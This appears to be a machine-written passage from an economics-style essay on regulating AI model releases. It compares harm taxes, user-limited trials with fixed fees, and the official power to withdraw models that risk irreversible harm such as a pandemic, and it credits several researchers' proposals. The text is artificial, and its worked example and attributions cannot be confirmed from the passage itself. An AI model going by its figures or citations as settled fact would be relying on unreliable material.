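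A tax fixed in advance leads to the right decision about full release. If the tax is more than the developer can earn, then in this theory the product does more harm than good and should be withdrawn. At the trial stage, however, the tax can't exceed the revenue from the trial, so it doesn't cover all the harm and the developer chooses too large a trial. A legal limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

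The size of the possible disaster is therefore a stronger argument against waiting to collect damages than against taxes in general. But an advance tax still depends on an estimate, and if officials set the tax ten times too low, the revenue would not help undo a pandemic.

### Combining the two

The case for keeping a tax is strongest for harms that are moderate and frequent enough to measure, such as fraud. One of a tax's main advantages is that it gives developers a reason to make their products safer. Guerreiro and colleagues leave this out, because their developer can choose how many people use its product but can't make the product safer. Suppose that an approved AI model does 0.4 of harm per user to each of the nine households and to the developer, and that a filter costing 1 per user would halve it. The filter would reduce total harm by 2 per user, but the developer's share of that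 is only 0.2, so it wouldn't buy the filter. If it paid a tax equal to the harm to the households, the filter would also cut its tax bill by 1.8 per user, and it would buy it. Approval alone gives a developer no reason to improve an AI model that has already passed.

When the harm is uncertain but the developer can still withdraw the AI model, a trial with a limited number of users and a fixed fee would suit the problem better. The fee could pay for the testing without changing what the developer does during the trial. Faivre and Cen recommend taxes as a complement to other forms of oversight, many of which lack money and staff. Koh and Sanguanmoo would set the fee as high as the developer would be willing to pay, but a lower fee, which a small developer might need, would not distort its decisions either.

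Officials need the power to block or withdraw an AI model that could cause irreversible harm. Neither a tax on damage nor the developer's own confidence gives enough protection against a pandemic, and an advance tax high enough to prevent the release would amount to a ban. Withdrawal can be temporary. Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit and Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary bans both allow wider use as evidence of safety improves.

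A law that combined a tax with withdrawal would still have a threshold where a small difference in test results meant withdrawal instead of a tax, so independent testers should decide which applies to an AI model. The law should also state that paying the tax doesn't protect an AI model from withdrawal, or a rich developer could try to pay to avoid it.
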